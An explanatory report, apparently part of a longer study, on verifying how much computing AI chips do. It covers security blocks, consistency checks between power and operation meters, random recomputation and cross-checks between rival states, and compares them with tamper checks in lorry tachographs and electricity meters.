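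This means that multiplying the versions' separate failure rates doesn't give their combined reliability, though extra versions can still be useful. The experiment dealt with accidental mistakes in one kind of program, so it provides little evidence about whether an energy sensor and an operation counter would fail together. It is much more relevant to firmware that several companies write from one specification. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processors would all run the same instructions, so a mistake in those instructions would affect all of them, whoever made the hardware. An attacker could also find shared failures more easily than Knight and Leveson could with random inputs, because it can search for the cases in which everything fails at once.

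### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's embedded off-switch takes redundancy furthest, because each of its thousands of security blocks independently determines whether the chip may keep working. A valid licence adds to a block's allowance, and each operation the block permits reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's work.

That part could be some addition, or a switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. A chip whose switches don't work produces wrong answers, so an attacker can't simply cut the blocks out.

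Most of a block's transistors check the licence's signature. Petrie cites a compact design for this with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors he allows for each block. The random number generator could need as few as 70 transistors.

Where possible, Petrie would also put several copies of the usage counter inside each block, so that altering one circuit would not be enough to defeat the metering. But if the copies share the line that signals each operation, blocking that line would make them all miss the same operations.

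Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Here the attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the chip. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of defeating each block would defeat all of 1,000 blocks on only about one chip in 23,000. This figure again assumes that the blocks are independent, but they have several things in common.

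The blocks share a power supply, so one voltage disturbance can reach them all. Petrie proposes having the blocks run their checks at random times, so that no single disturbance could hit every block at the right moment for an attack, and adding detectors that reset a block's allowance. The blocks may also share a design, so that one logical flaw affects every copy. Petrie suggests making several physical layouts from the main design, but this would only move the transistors and leave the flaw in place.

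Petrie's better answer is to mix in blocks that work in different ways. Some would have no random number generator, some would use secret keys instead of public-key signatures, and some would use no cryptography at all. A block of this last kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the regulator, and each licence has to contain 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. Over five years, about 100 licences would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A forger would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations at one guess a second would take about a year. His figure assumes the forger has to answer the request it is given and can't wait for an easier one.

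The regulator's private key is a common cause of failure outside the chip, because anyone who stole it could license every block that accepts signatures made with it. Petrie would require several parties to cooperate in using the key, and would give different batches of chips different keys. The blocks that record licences in antifuses would probably not be fully independent either, since he expects several of them to share one source of high voltage.

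It isn't clear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. Petrie writes in one place that it would be every block and in another the majority. The number depends on how well the chip works with some of its circuits disabled. Manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off, so an attacker might settle for the sections it had unlocked. Petrie does consider programs that avoid the blocks altogether, and recommends auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path.

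All of this is still theoretical. Petrie reports no prototype, and nobody has tested whether attacks on neighbouring blocks fail independently. He acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Ansari adds that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them, though Petrie lists a secure enclosure as a possible extra.

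The blocks also count down a licence and don't report usage, so they are not yet the meters a regulator would need. Petrie mentions as future work that each block could sign a record of the computations it had allowed. That would produce thousands of readings from different parts of the chip, but every block would then hold a private key that needs protecting.

### One metric or several

Petrie's earlier licensing design meters only clock cycles, partly because it is simple to write rules about running time and partly because a chip might be able to detect tampering by comparing its several clocks. O'Gara and colleagues also credit him with saying that clock cycles carry a lower risk of tampering, but he doesn't make that claim in his own list of reasons.

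Comparing a chip's clocks provides limited redundancy, because they often take their timing from a single reference and may all slow down with it. This hardly matters for a licence measured in cycles, since the arithmetic slows down too and the owner gains nothing. The danger is a meter that misses cycles while the arithmetic units run at full speed. Comparing clocks could reveal this if a false signal affected only the meter's clock, but not if the meter's counter was miscounting.

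O'Gara and colleagues reply that several metrics would reduce the risk from tampering and let regulators adapt if AI development came to depend on different resources. But they accept, in discussing trusted execution environments, that access to more of the chip increases the risk of leaking confidential data and the number of places to attack. Building in more metrics would also take longer, which matters to Petrie, who wanted something ready within a year.

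Much of the disagreement comes from the two papers' different purposes. If a licence only has to stop a smuggled chip after a week or two, a count of clock cycles is probably enough to start with. The most useful addition would be an energy reading that doesn't pass through the same firmware. A rule about training compute would need a count of operations, with energy or memory traffic measured separately to check it.

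## Consistency checks between readings

To compare a count of operations with an energy reading, the verifier has to know how much energy those operations should have used. In a consistency check, the verifier uses one meter's figure to predict another meter's reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. The check fails if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance has to be wide enough to cover unintentional errors in the meters and the prediction, so tampering can go undetected if it keeps the difference within that tolerance.

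### Physical bounds

Some predictions are limits that hold for any program:

- Operations cannot exceed clock cycles × peak operations per cycle.
- Bytes moved cannot exceed bandwidth × time.
- Energy cannot fall below operations × the least energy per operation.

A chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a clock that ticks a billion times a second, can do at most a million operations per cycle. If the chip runs at full speed and its cycle counter misses one tick in four, the meters will show 1.33 million operations per cycle, which is impossible. A memory that moves at most 3 terabytes a second needs at least 100 seconds to move 300 terabytes, so a timer that shows 75 seconds must be slow. If each operation needs at least 0.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second need at least 240 watts, so a power reading of 170 watts must be false.

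Even an unusual program can't break these bounds, so a broken bound means that a meter is wrong. But when the chip is running well below its limits, a meter can be far off without breaking them. At 40 per cent use, the cycle counter could lose 60 per cent of its ticks before the readings broke a bound.

These checks also detect only readings of cycles, time or energy that are too low for the operations or bytes recorded. They can't detect an operation counter that misses half its events, because a chip can waste any amount of time and energy. Undercounting operations is the falsification that matters most for a rule about training compute. To catch it, the verifier has to predict how much energy the chip should have used, which is harder than calculating the minimum it could have used.

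### A counter checked against a power meter

Suppose the same chip draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at full load, and that its power rises linearly with use. At 40 per cent use it does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 100 + 0.4 × 600 = 340 watts. If its counter reports only half the work, the verifier will predict a draw of 220 watts. The measured 340 watts is 55 per cent higher, so the check fails.

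A more cautious owner would understate use by less. If the tolerance is 15 per cent of the predicted reading, the lowest prediction that passes is 340 ÷ 1.15, or about 296 watts, which corresponds to 32.6 per cent use. The owner can then report 32.6 per cent instead of 40 and hide about 18 per cent of the work. Ten thousand such chips could hide 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, in a little over five months.

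If the tolerance *t* and true use *u* are both written as fractions, the owner can hide a share of the work equal to *t*/(1 + *t*) × (1 + 1/(6*u*)). The 6 is the ratio of the chip's working power (600 watts) to its idle power (100 watts).

| Tolerance | Work hidden at 10% use | At 40% use | At full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| 15% | 35% | 18% | 15% |

The check is weakest on a lightly used chip, because the tolerance is a percentage of total power, much of which is idle power. At 2.5 per cent use, the chip draws 115 watts, which is close enough to its idle power that the owner could report no work at all and still pass. It would help to subtract the idle power first and apply the tolerance only to the remaining working power. A 15 per cent tolerance would then let the owner hide 13 per cent of the work at any level of use, though on a nearly idle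 chip the sensor's own error might be larger than that tolerance.

A developer just over the threshold may need to hide only 4 per cent. Preventing that at 40 per cent use would require a tolerance below about 2.9 per cent. The regulator could instead allow for the hidden work by acting on any reported total above 8.2 × 10²⁴. Developers who really had stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ would then face obligations the law didn't intend for them.

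### Adding up small discrepancies

If an owner cheats as much as the tolerance allows, the measured power is above the prediction every time. Random errors fall on both sides of the prediction and mostly cancel out, so the verifier can learn more from many readings together than from each one alone.

Suppose the verifier compares the meters once a minute, and the random error in each comparison has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, so a tolerance of 15 per cent is three standard deviations. The average of a day's 1,440 comparisons has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √1,440, or 0.13 per cent. The verifier can therefore set a tolerance of 0.4 per cent on the daily average, which is also three standard deviations. The owner can then hide less than 0.6 per cent of the work, compared with 18 per cent before.

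Waiting for the end of the day isn't necessary. Engineers who watch for slow drift in factory processes use a running sum, often called a CUSUM. After each comparison, the verifier updates the sum as follows:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + discrepancy − allowance)

The allowance is a small amount subtracted each time so that honest errors don't build up. Keeping the sum at or above zero prevents an honest month from offsetting later cheating. With an allowance of 1 percentage point, an owner who cheats at the 15 per cent limit would push the sum to about 140 in ten minutes, while honest errors would usually leave it below 40. A steady discrepancy of 2 per cent would take a little over two hours to bring the sum to 140.

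However, the verifier can't use a running sum to distinguish steady falsification from a constant calibration error. If a power sensor always reads 2 per cent high, an honest owner's discrepancies keep adding up. The allowance must therefore be at least as large as the worst calibration error the verifier expects from an untampered chip. If that error is 2 per cent, the tolerance on the daily average rises to 2.4 per cent, and an owner with an accurate sensor can hide 3.3 per cent of the work. An owner whose sensor happens to read 2 per cent low can hide about 6 per cent. Measuring for longer doesn't reduce either figure by much.

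There is some evidence that differences between chips are a bigger problem than random error. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed ten standard workloads 24 times each on one Nvidia workstation card. The typical deviation from the median speed was 0.6 per cent or less for every workload. But two cards of the same model differed by 2.2 to 2.6 per cent on matrix multiplication, and the same card was always faster. These figures are for speed, not power, but if both cards draw the same power, their energy per operation differs by a similar amount.

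The verifier could remove much of this constant error by measuring each chip before delivery, but some of it would return as the chip aged or its surroundings changed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, cites Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Air temperature can affect how fast chips run, so a prediction that ignored it could be slightly wrong for hours at a time.

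### Sampling gaps in power sensors

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have included a power sensor since the Tesla K20. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source measuring tool, reports that manufacturers' software usually returns only averaged values. Nvidia added instantaneous readings in a driver update in May 2023, but these still update only about ten times a second. Energy-efficiency researchers have had to run their test programs for several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough samples.

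*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs through nvidia-smi, Nvidia's usual monitoring program. The experiment switched a load on and off in a 20-millisecond cycle and timed how long each power reading stayed the same. The readings updated 10 to 50 times a second. A GPU runs more than a billion clock cycles a second, so tens of millions can pass between updates.

Suppose the chip in the example repeatedly works at full load for 40 milliseconds and then rests for 60. Its average use is 40 per cent and its average power is 340 watts. A sensor that takes an instantaneous reading every 100 milliseconds could show 700 watts every time or 100 watts every time, depending on when it started. In the second case, the chip would appear idle.

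A sensor that averages over the whole interval would read 340 watts, so the averaging that researchers complain about is useful in a compute meter, which needs total energy more than millisecond detail. Instantaneous samples can also work if the owner can't predict their timing. Ten randomly timed samples a second would put the hourly average within a few watts of the true figure. Baker and colleagues recommend measuring either at random times or so often that nobody could practically reduce the load just before each measurement.

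They also discuss where to put the sensors. A few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors, which adds error. Measuring each AI chip avoids this, but may require an extra part between every chip and its power supply. Precise results across the world's data centres would require millions of sensors.

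### Checking an idle chip with puzzles

Monfared and colleagues tried a different kind of check, which needs no trusted counter or power sensor. A challenger sends the GPU a task and measures how long the answer takes. The answer arrives late if the GPU is busy with other work. The measured time is compared with the time predicted for an otherwise idle chip, and a slow response contradicts an owner's report that the chip is doing no other work.

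The researchers tested four kinds of task on Nvidia's T4 and H100:

| Task | What the GPU does | Part of the chip under test |
|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Tries inputs until one gives an acceptable result | General arithmetic units and memory |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large grids of numbers | Tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic |
| Sequential puzzle | Performs steps that can't run in parallel | General arithmetic units |
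| Memory test | Reads unpredictable parts of a large stored file | The GPU's own memory |

Running language models alongside the puzzles slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. Solution times for the search puzzle followed an exponential distribution, because success depends on luck. The standard deviation of such a distribution equals its average, so the average over 100 puzzles is still uncertain by about 10 per cent. The sequential puzzle gave much more consistent times.

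The memory test gave the clearest result. The challenger stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and later asked for a calculation that needed all of it. When the data had moved to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that it forced some of the data out, which was detectable from the delay.

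An owner could pause hidden work whenever a puzzle arrived, so the three calculation puzzles have to run almost continuously. In ten-minute trials, the puzzles increased power use and slowed legitimate work. The memory test ran at random times up to two minutes apart and had little effect on speed or power, but it reserved most of the H100's memory. Reserving that much memory might be acceptable on a chip that is supposed to be idle, but it is hardly acceptable on one training a model.

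Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and didn't measure how often the tests would be wrong. They describe the results as signs of use rather than proof. The tests show whether a GPU has spare capacity at a particular moment, and a regulator couldn't easily turn that into a monthly total.

### Work that uses different amounts of energy

The example assumed that 40 per cent use always means 340 watts, but the relation between use and power varies in real programs. Alpay and Başaran's measurements on a card with a 300-watt limit show how much it can vary. Dividing the power by the speed gives the energy per operation.

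| Work on the card at 300 watts | Trillion operations a second | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, 8-bit numbers | 484 | 0.6 |
| Matrix product, 16-bit numbers | 242 | 1.2 |
| Matrix product, TF32 (a format that covers a wider range of values) | 118 | 2.5 |
| Moving data to and from memory | Very few | Not meaningful |

The power reading is the same in all four cases, although the amount of arithmetic varies by a factor of four among the matrix products alone. The power reading therefore doesn't show whether a chip is mostly doing arithmetic or mostly moving data.

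This allows an owner to hide work by misdescribing it. Suppose the example chip uses 0.6 picojoules of working energy for a 16-bit operation and 0.3 for an 8-bit one. At 340 watts it could be doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit numbers or 8 × 10¹⁴ in 8-bit numbers. If the owner does the 8-bit work but declares it as 16-bit and halves the count, the power check finds no discrepancy, so reducing the tolerance wouldn't reveal the missing half of the work.

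A better prediction would treat each kind of work separately:

power = idle power + (rate of each kind of operation × its energy) + (bytes moved per second × energy per byte)

Extra meters limit how an owner can explain a mismatch between readings. If the compute counter shows 20 per cent use and the owner blames memory traffic for the 120 watts this doesn't account for, a separate count of bytes moved should show that traffic. This helps only if the two counts are independent.

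Baker and colleagues list other legitimate causes of variation. Running the clock faster raises power proportionally more than speed. Chips leak some power even when their transistors aren't switching, and cooling affects how fast they can run. The values of the numbers also affect power use, though less than their format does. Multiplying grids of zeros takes less power than multiplying random numbers, because fewer transistors switch. If the verifier calibrates a chip with random numbers, a declared program that multiplies zeros will use less power than predicted, and the chip's owner could use the difference for undeclared work.

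Even so, they think the relation between power and operations could be modelled with small errors for any given type of workload. This may be right, but the problem is then to find out which type of workload the chip was running.

### Accounting for declared work

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement, one of which uses sensors outside the chips for compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing took place in a data centre and checks that the owner's declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues suggest three methods, each of which leaves different opportunities to cheat.

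The simplest method counts the hours chips were active and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. In a day at 40 per cent use, the example chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A verifier who thinks a competent owner should reach 50 per cent use would expect the same work to take 19.2 hours, leaving 4.8 hours unexplained. The owner might have spent those hours on secret work, or might just have an inefficient program. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent to avoid accusing such an owner, an owner with a more efficient program could do the declared work in 19.2 hours and have 4.8 hours left for secret work.

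No single agreed utilisation figure could fit all AI work. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical peak, but that utilisation across all AI work ranges from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. They suggest helping owners of inefficient programs to improve them, perhaps with compensation.

Another method estimates the number of operations from the chip's power use and compares it with the declared total. But training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which uses energy without adding to the useful total. If the verifier allows for this by accepting four operations for every three useful ones, an owner who avoids recalculating can use a quarter of the chip's operations for something else. Banning recalculation would prevent this but make honest training considerably less efficient.

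The remaining method uses the physical signature of the work, the pattern of power, network traffic or other measurements over time. A training run repeats similar steps for weeks, so its power trace has a repeating pattern that the verifier could learn by running the same program on a trusted copy of the hardware. If the trace in the data centre matches, the verifier accepts that the program accounts for those hours.

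Baker and colleagues warn, though, that an owner could perhaps condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its physical signature. The declared work would then appear to fill the whole day while leaving time for undeclared work. They don't report a successful attempt, and they call for research into whether such attacks are feasible and what extra measurements would defeat them. Until someone tries it, a matching signature is better evidence of the kind of work that ran than of the amount.

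Measurements can also fit a false claim when the same chips could have done several kinds of work. In an example by Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner claims to have done A on the first server and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations, but actually did B on the first and A on the second, for a total of 400. Each server's measurements fit the claim, even though it omits half the work. The remedy is to require the owner to explain why the work wasn't arranged efficiently, since an honest owner would normally have put each workload on the server that suited it.

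Baker and colleagues conclude that checks from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of computing going undeclared. Tolerating that fraction is likely to become less acceptable as developers learn to get the same results from less compute. An allowance of 5 per cent might be too little to build a dangerous model one year but enough a few years later.

### Recomputing a random sample

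Accounting works only if the declared work took place. Suppose the example chip's counter accurately shows 40 per cent use, but half of that use was a secret training run that the owner declares as ordinary customer requests. The count would still agree with the power reading, so the verifier would have to examine the work itself to find the lie.

A verifier can check the declared calculations by picking some at random and redoing them. Before learning which ones the verifier will choose, the owner must commit to the records, usually by sending a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier recomputes *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When half the records are false, ten checks miss them all only about once in a thousand times.

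Cankaya calculates that 300 checks give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who falsified 1 per cent of the records. If the owner falsified only 0.1 per cent, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't depend on how many records there are, so a larger data centre needs hardly any more checking. The calculation assumes that recomputing a false record always exposes it.

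Recomputation also works only if the false work appears in the records. In the earlier example, the owner lowered the count to hide 18 per cent of the work and never declared that work, so recomputing every declared record would find nothing wrong. Recomputation shows that the declared work happened, but the verifier still needs power, time or another reading to show that nothing else did.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Alpay and Başaran use Freivalds' algorithm to check matrix products. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier chooses a random list of numbers *x*, multiplies *B* by *x* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* multiplied by *x*. If *C* is wrong, one test misses the error at most half the time, and eight tests miss it at most once in 256 times. For matrices with 8,192 rows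 and columns, eight tests take about 0.3 per cent of the arithmetic of multiplying the matrices again.

Computers round their results, so the check gives a small difference even for a correct product. Alpay and Başaran set the tolerance at three times the largest difference they measured in correct products. When they changed a single binary digit, the test rejected the product. They then kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, under heavy and rapidly changing load for 14 minutes and checked 139,264 products. They found no natural errors, and the rounding difference was the same at 45 °C and 80 °C.

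If the checks are independent, finding no errors in that many checks gives 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below about 1 in 46,000. But the experiment ran on one healthy card for less than a quarter of an hour, and a large fleet will contain some defective chips. The experiment tested whether the arithmetic was correct, so it provides no evidence that the card's counters or power sensor would accurately measure how much arithmetic the card had done.

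The tolerance in this check also allows some cheating. On an H200, Alpay and Başaran found that a false result could differ from the true one by up to 0.1 per cent with 16-bit numbers and 0.5 per cent with 8-bit numbers and still pass. This limit did not apply if the cheat knew the random numbers in advance. In that case, they constructed a result that was wrong by 50 per cent, and four identical machines using the same test accepted it. Deriving the random numbers from a hash of the claimed result solved this, because changing the result also changed the test.

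If calculations could be repeated exactly, the check would need no tolerance. In the same study, all the ordinary matrix products were identical to the last digit across repeated runs and on two cards of the same model. Some other operations, which add numbers in an unpredictable order, varied. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce AI calculations exactly if the owner avoids such operations and records the hardware model, software versions, model weights, division of work between chips and batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes during normal use, so the extra record would be small.

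An exact match still doesn't prove that the declared calculation was real training. Baker and colleagues note that an owner might construct a believable set of training results without having done the work. They propose further checks on the code and data, but list detecting such forgeries as an open problem.

### Matching data sent with data received

The verifier can also compare readings from chips that exchange data. If one chip reports sending 100 gigabytes to another, the other should report receiving 100 gigabytes. This check doesn't require a model of the workload, and its tolerance can be very small. Data in transit when the verifier takes a reading may cause a brief mismatch, but the running totals will soon agree again. If both chips also report a hash of the data they sent or received, the verifier can detect changed data as well as missing data.

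This could expose falsifications affecting a small share of the fleet. In the earlier case, an owner blanks all the meters on 400 of 10,000 chips. If every chip exchanges data with every other, each of the 400 leaves 9,600 partners with records that don't match. If the chips form a ring and each sends data only to the next, blanking the meters on 400 consecutive chips leaves just two mismatched links, one at each end of the group, which is enough to reveal the tampering only if the tolerance is close to zero.

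The owner can avoid any mismatch by running the secret work on 400 chips that communicate only with one another. Reducing every chip's traffic reading by the same percentage would also pass the check, since the sender's and receiver's figures would still agree. Traffic also indicates only roughly how much arithmetic the chips have done. In a common form of training, each chip processes a batch of examples and then exchanges its results with the others. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the arithmetic, but the exchange stays about the same size. Matching therefore protects the traffic readings more than it verifies the operation count.

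Measuring the traffic from outside is also difficult. Baker and colleagues say that intercepting all communication between AI chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced network hardware, much of which is proprietary or built into the same package as the chips. If the chips encrypt their messages, the verifier also needs the key to read them. Devices further from the chips are easier to install but miss much of the traffic.

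### Cross-checks between rivals

All these checks need a computer to compare the readings. Cankaya's draft combines the kind of traffic-fingerprinting device described earlier with random recomputation, so that rival states don't both have to trust the same digital part. The only parts that both must trust are optical splitters, one-way data links and physical enclosures, which are simple enough to inspect. Each side uses its own computers for everything else.

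The fingerprinting devices send the verifier hashes of network traffic, and the owner stores the original data. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre, where at least three separate computer systems recompute the work. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts a second, and a third party supplies another. Splitters give every system the same input, and a result can leave the room only if all the systems agree.

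Cankaya treats three kinds of failure differently. If the owner can't produce data that matches the hash, the owner fails the check. If the recomputed output differs from the recorded one, the owner may have lied about the work or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. If the three systems disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

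The owner also worries that the verifier's equipment will leak secrets, for instance through the timing of its signals, so the owner's gateway resends each message with new timing. Since the verifier doesn't trust that gateway, a splitter returns a copy of the forwarded message to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original. This is the same kind of check as matching traffic between two chips, but here it protects both sides. One small leak remains, because the verifier's device could deliberately give a wrong answer and use the resulting failure as a signal. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of such faults.

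Recomputing AI work requires fast chips, which are too complicated to inspect fully. The draft therefore pairs each side's fast machine with a small, simple device that the side trusts. The small device gives the fast machine the inputs but withholds the answer the owner claimed, so a compromised machine can't just copy it. The small device then only has to compare the two results.

Cryptography might eventually replace the room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. Producing one still takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the verifier would need proofs for only a small sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the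 verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the declared requests broke the rules.

Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya invites readers to find its mistakes. The draft also questions the value of metering alone, because a total of training operations reveals too little about whether a state is following rules on how it develops and uses AI. This objection is fair for a treaty that bans particular uses, but much weaker for a rule that only sets a compute threshold.

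Even this design needs a way to find work that the owner never declared. Cankaya proposes simulating how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work should occupy, and comparing the result with what the machines produced. The draft covers this in only two short paragraphs because the research behind it hasn't been published yet.

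## Tamper checks in electricity meters and lorry tachographs

No AI chip is publicly known to have run consistency checks against an owner who was trying to cheat. But lorry operators and electricity customers have had physical access to meters for decades, and both can save money by making the meters read low.

### Magnets and the parked lorry

A tachograph records when a lorry or coach is moving and what its driver is doing. European Union law limits driving hours, and officers rely on this record to enforce the limits. A sensor at the gearbox detects motion and sends an encrypted signal along a cable to the vehicle unit in the cab, which stores the record.

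The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) puts staff at 30 to 40 per cent of a haulier's costs, so a firm whose drivers skip their rest can undercut its rivals. Police forces were finding magnets and "exotic devices" that altered the sensor's signal and could make a moving lorry appear parked. Such devices were on sale, and popular television programmes in the Netherlands, Italy and France had explained the magnet trick. Encrypting the signal didn't help, because a magnet disturbs the detection of motion itself.

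The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) introduced two requirements, which applied from October 2012. New motion sensors had to either be immune to magnetic fields or react to them so that the vehicle unit recorded a fault. The vehicle unit also had to check the sensor against at least one independent source of motion data, which could be satellite positioning, the mobile phone network or other moving parts of the vehicle.

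Operators could keep the tachographs they already had if these still worked. About six million vehicles carried one at the end of 2010, and buyers registered around 400,000 new commercial vehicles a year. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet would take 15 years.

### How the motion-conflict check works

Under the 2009 rule, the vehicle unit records a "vehicle motion conflict" when the sensor shows zero speed but an independent source shows movement for more than one uninterrupted minute. The rule also lets manufacturers compare the two speeds.

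A later generation, the smart tachograph, has a satellite receiver, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires it to compare satellite speed with sensor speed. At least every ten seconds, the vehicle unit takes the absolute difference between the two. It discards the six largest of the 30 differences from five minutes of movement and averages the rest. If the average stays above 10 km/h for five minutes of movement, the unit records a conflict.

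If a lorry is travelling at 80 km/h and its sensor shows zero, the difference is eight times this tolerance. A sensor that shows 72 km/h passes the check. This hides a tenth of the distance but none of the driving time, because the tachograph still records that the lorry is being driven. A wide tolerance is therefore acceptable for a tachograph, but not for a rule about training compute, which depends on the total amount used.

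Discarding the largest differences stops a brief error from causing a false alarm, but it also discards a real disagreement that lasts no more than one minute in every five. Another rule, in the 2009 regulation, limits what a driver could gain from this by counting a minute between two minutes of driving as driving too.

The vehicle unit ignores conflicts on ferries and trains, where a lorry moves without turning its wheels. It also makes no comparison when the satellite position is unavailable, which is more troubling. As adopted in 2016, the regulation required the unit to record a missing satellite position only after three hours. The unit also compares its clock with satellite time, and records and corrects any difference of more than a minute. This check would detect a slow clock in a lorry, a fault that could lower several readings together on a chip.

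In *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018) tested the speed comparison for the Commission's own research centre. They drove three vehicles around the centre's campus and along Italian motorways with tunnels, and collected more than ten hours of data. The comparison produced no false alarms, and short gaps in the satellite signal had little effect.

Ten hours is a small sample. If false alarms occur independently, seeing none in that time is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 3.3 hours, or about 12 in a 40-hour week. The tests also used vehicles lighter than the lorries the rule covers, and a reader for the car's standard diagnostic port instead of the tachograph's sensor.

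Borio and colleagues also considered simple data manipulation and concluded that an attacker would have to falsify both speeds at once and make them agree. That is harder than using a magnet, but they acknowledge that false satellite signals can make a moving vehicle appear stationary.

### What follows a recorded conflict

After a conflict, the lorry keeps running and the vehicle unit records the event for someone to inspect. The 2009 regulation requires the unit to store when the event began and ended, which cards were inserted and how many similar events happened that day. The unit keeps the longest event from each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five longest from the past year. An operator therefore can't push a long conflict out of the memory by causing hundreds of short ones.

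At the next inspection, the workshop looks for manipulation devices. If the manufacturer or the national authority considers a recorded event a security risk, the workshop must also check that the sensor on the gearbox is the one registered in the vehicle unit. It must keep its findings about broken seals and manipulation devices for at least two years. Newer tachographs can send a short radio message that helps officers choose which lorries to stop.

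Breaking into a satellite receiver mounted outside the vehicle unit brings a stronger response. The receiver must erase its memory, including its cryptographic keys, and the vehicle unit records the tampering.

All this depends on honest inspectors and good seals. In 2011 the European Commission reported that no European standard set a minimum quality for tachograph seals, that some were easy to forge and that fakes were on sale online. Some operators sealed devices that didn't need seals, to avoid fines from officers who didn't know the rules. The workshops were another weak point. The assessment estimates that around 30 per cent of the old network had a history of fraud, and countries tried to exclude these workshops when choosing which ones would handle digital tachographs.

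### What inspections found

European officers carried out nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008 and found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment, or about 3 for every 100 checks. Police and inspection bodies told the European Commission informally that about 30 per cent of tachograph offences involved physical manipulation of the signal. Together, these figures suggest that about one check in a hundred found such manipulation. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks.

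Such a wide range is a reason not to trust any single figure. Officers tend to stop lorries that look suspicious, which raises the measured rate, but they can also miss a device hidden near the gearbox, which lowers it. The Commission had no reliable historical data on fraud.

These figures all come from before October 2012, so they can't show whether the conflict rule reduced manipulation. The Commission expected the rule to make cheating "more complicated", but not impossible. Later inspection figures could also mislead, because inspectors with a better check can find more offences even when fewer are committed.

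The same bodies attributed around 40 per cent of tachograph fraud to misuse of driver cards, such as driving with someone else's card. The tachograph then records the lorry's movements correctly but under the wrong driver, which a second motion source can't reveal. The equivalent on AI chips is a copied signing key.

### Live and neutral currents

Some electricity meters use a simpler check, comparing the current in the live conductor with the current in the neutral. In an ordinary single-phase supply, current enters a building through the live conductor and returns through the neutral, so the two should be equal. A meter with a sensor on only one conductor misses any current that bypasses the sensor. Meters that measure both record an event if the difference exceeds a tolerance.

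If the live sensor shows 10 amps and the neutral sensor shows 6, the power at 230 volts is 2.3 kilowatts by the first reading and 1.38 kilowatts by the second. Some meters continue billing on the higher value, on the assumption that tampering makes a reading too low. The customer then gains nothing by falsifying one reading, and an honest customer still has electricity while the company investigates.

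If the same amount of current bypasses both sensors, the readings still agree and the bill is too low. Faulty wiring can make the currents differ without any tampering. If two flats share a neutral conductor by mistake, for example, one flat's neutral sensor may measure some of the other's current, and billing on the higher value would charge the wrong household.

### Balancing a transformer against its customers

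A balance check can catch tampering that affects both sensors. The electricity company measures the output of the transformer that supplies a street, subtracts the expected losses in the cables, and compares the result with the total from the customers' meters. A customer who lowers their own reading increases the difference between the two figures, and would also have to falsify the company's meter to hide it.

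Suppose 50 homes each use 10 kilowatt-hours in a day and the cables lose 15 in total, so the transformer supplies 515. If one home's meter records no use, the other 49 add up to 490, which leaves 10 kilowatt-hours unexplained after losses. That is about 2 per cent of the transformer's output. If the estimate of losses could be wrong by 3 per cent of output, one household could hide its entire use.

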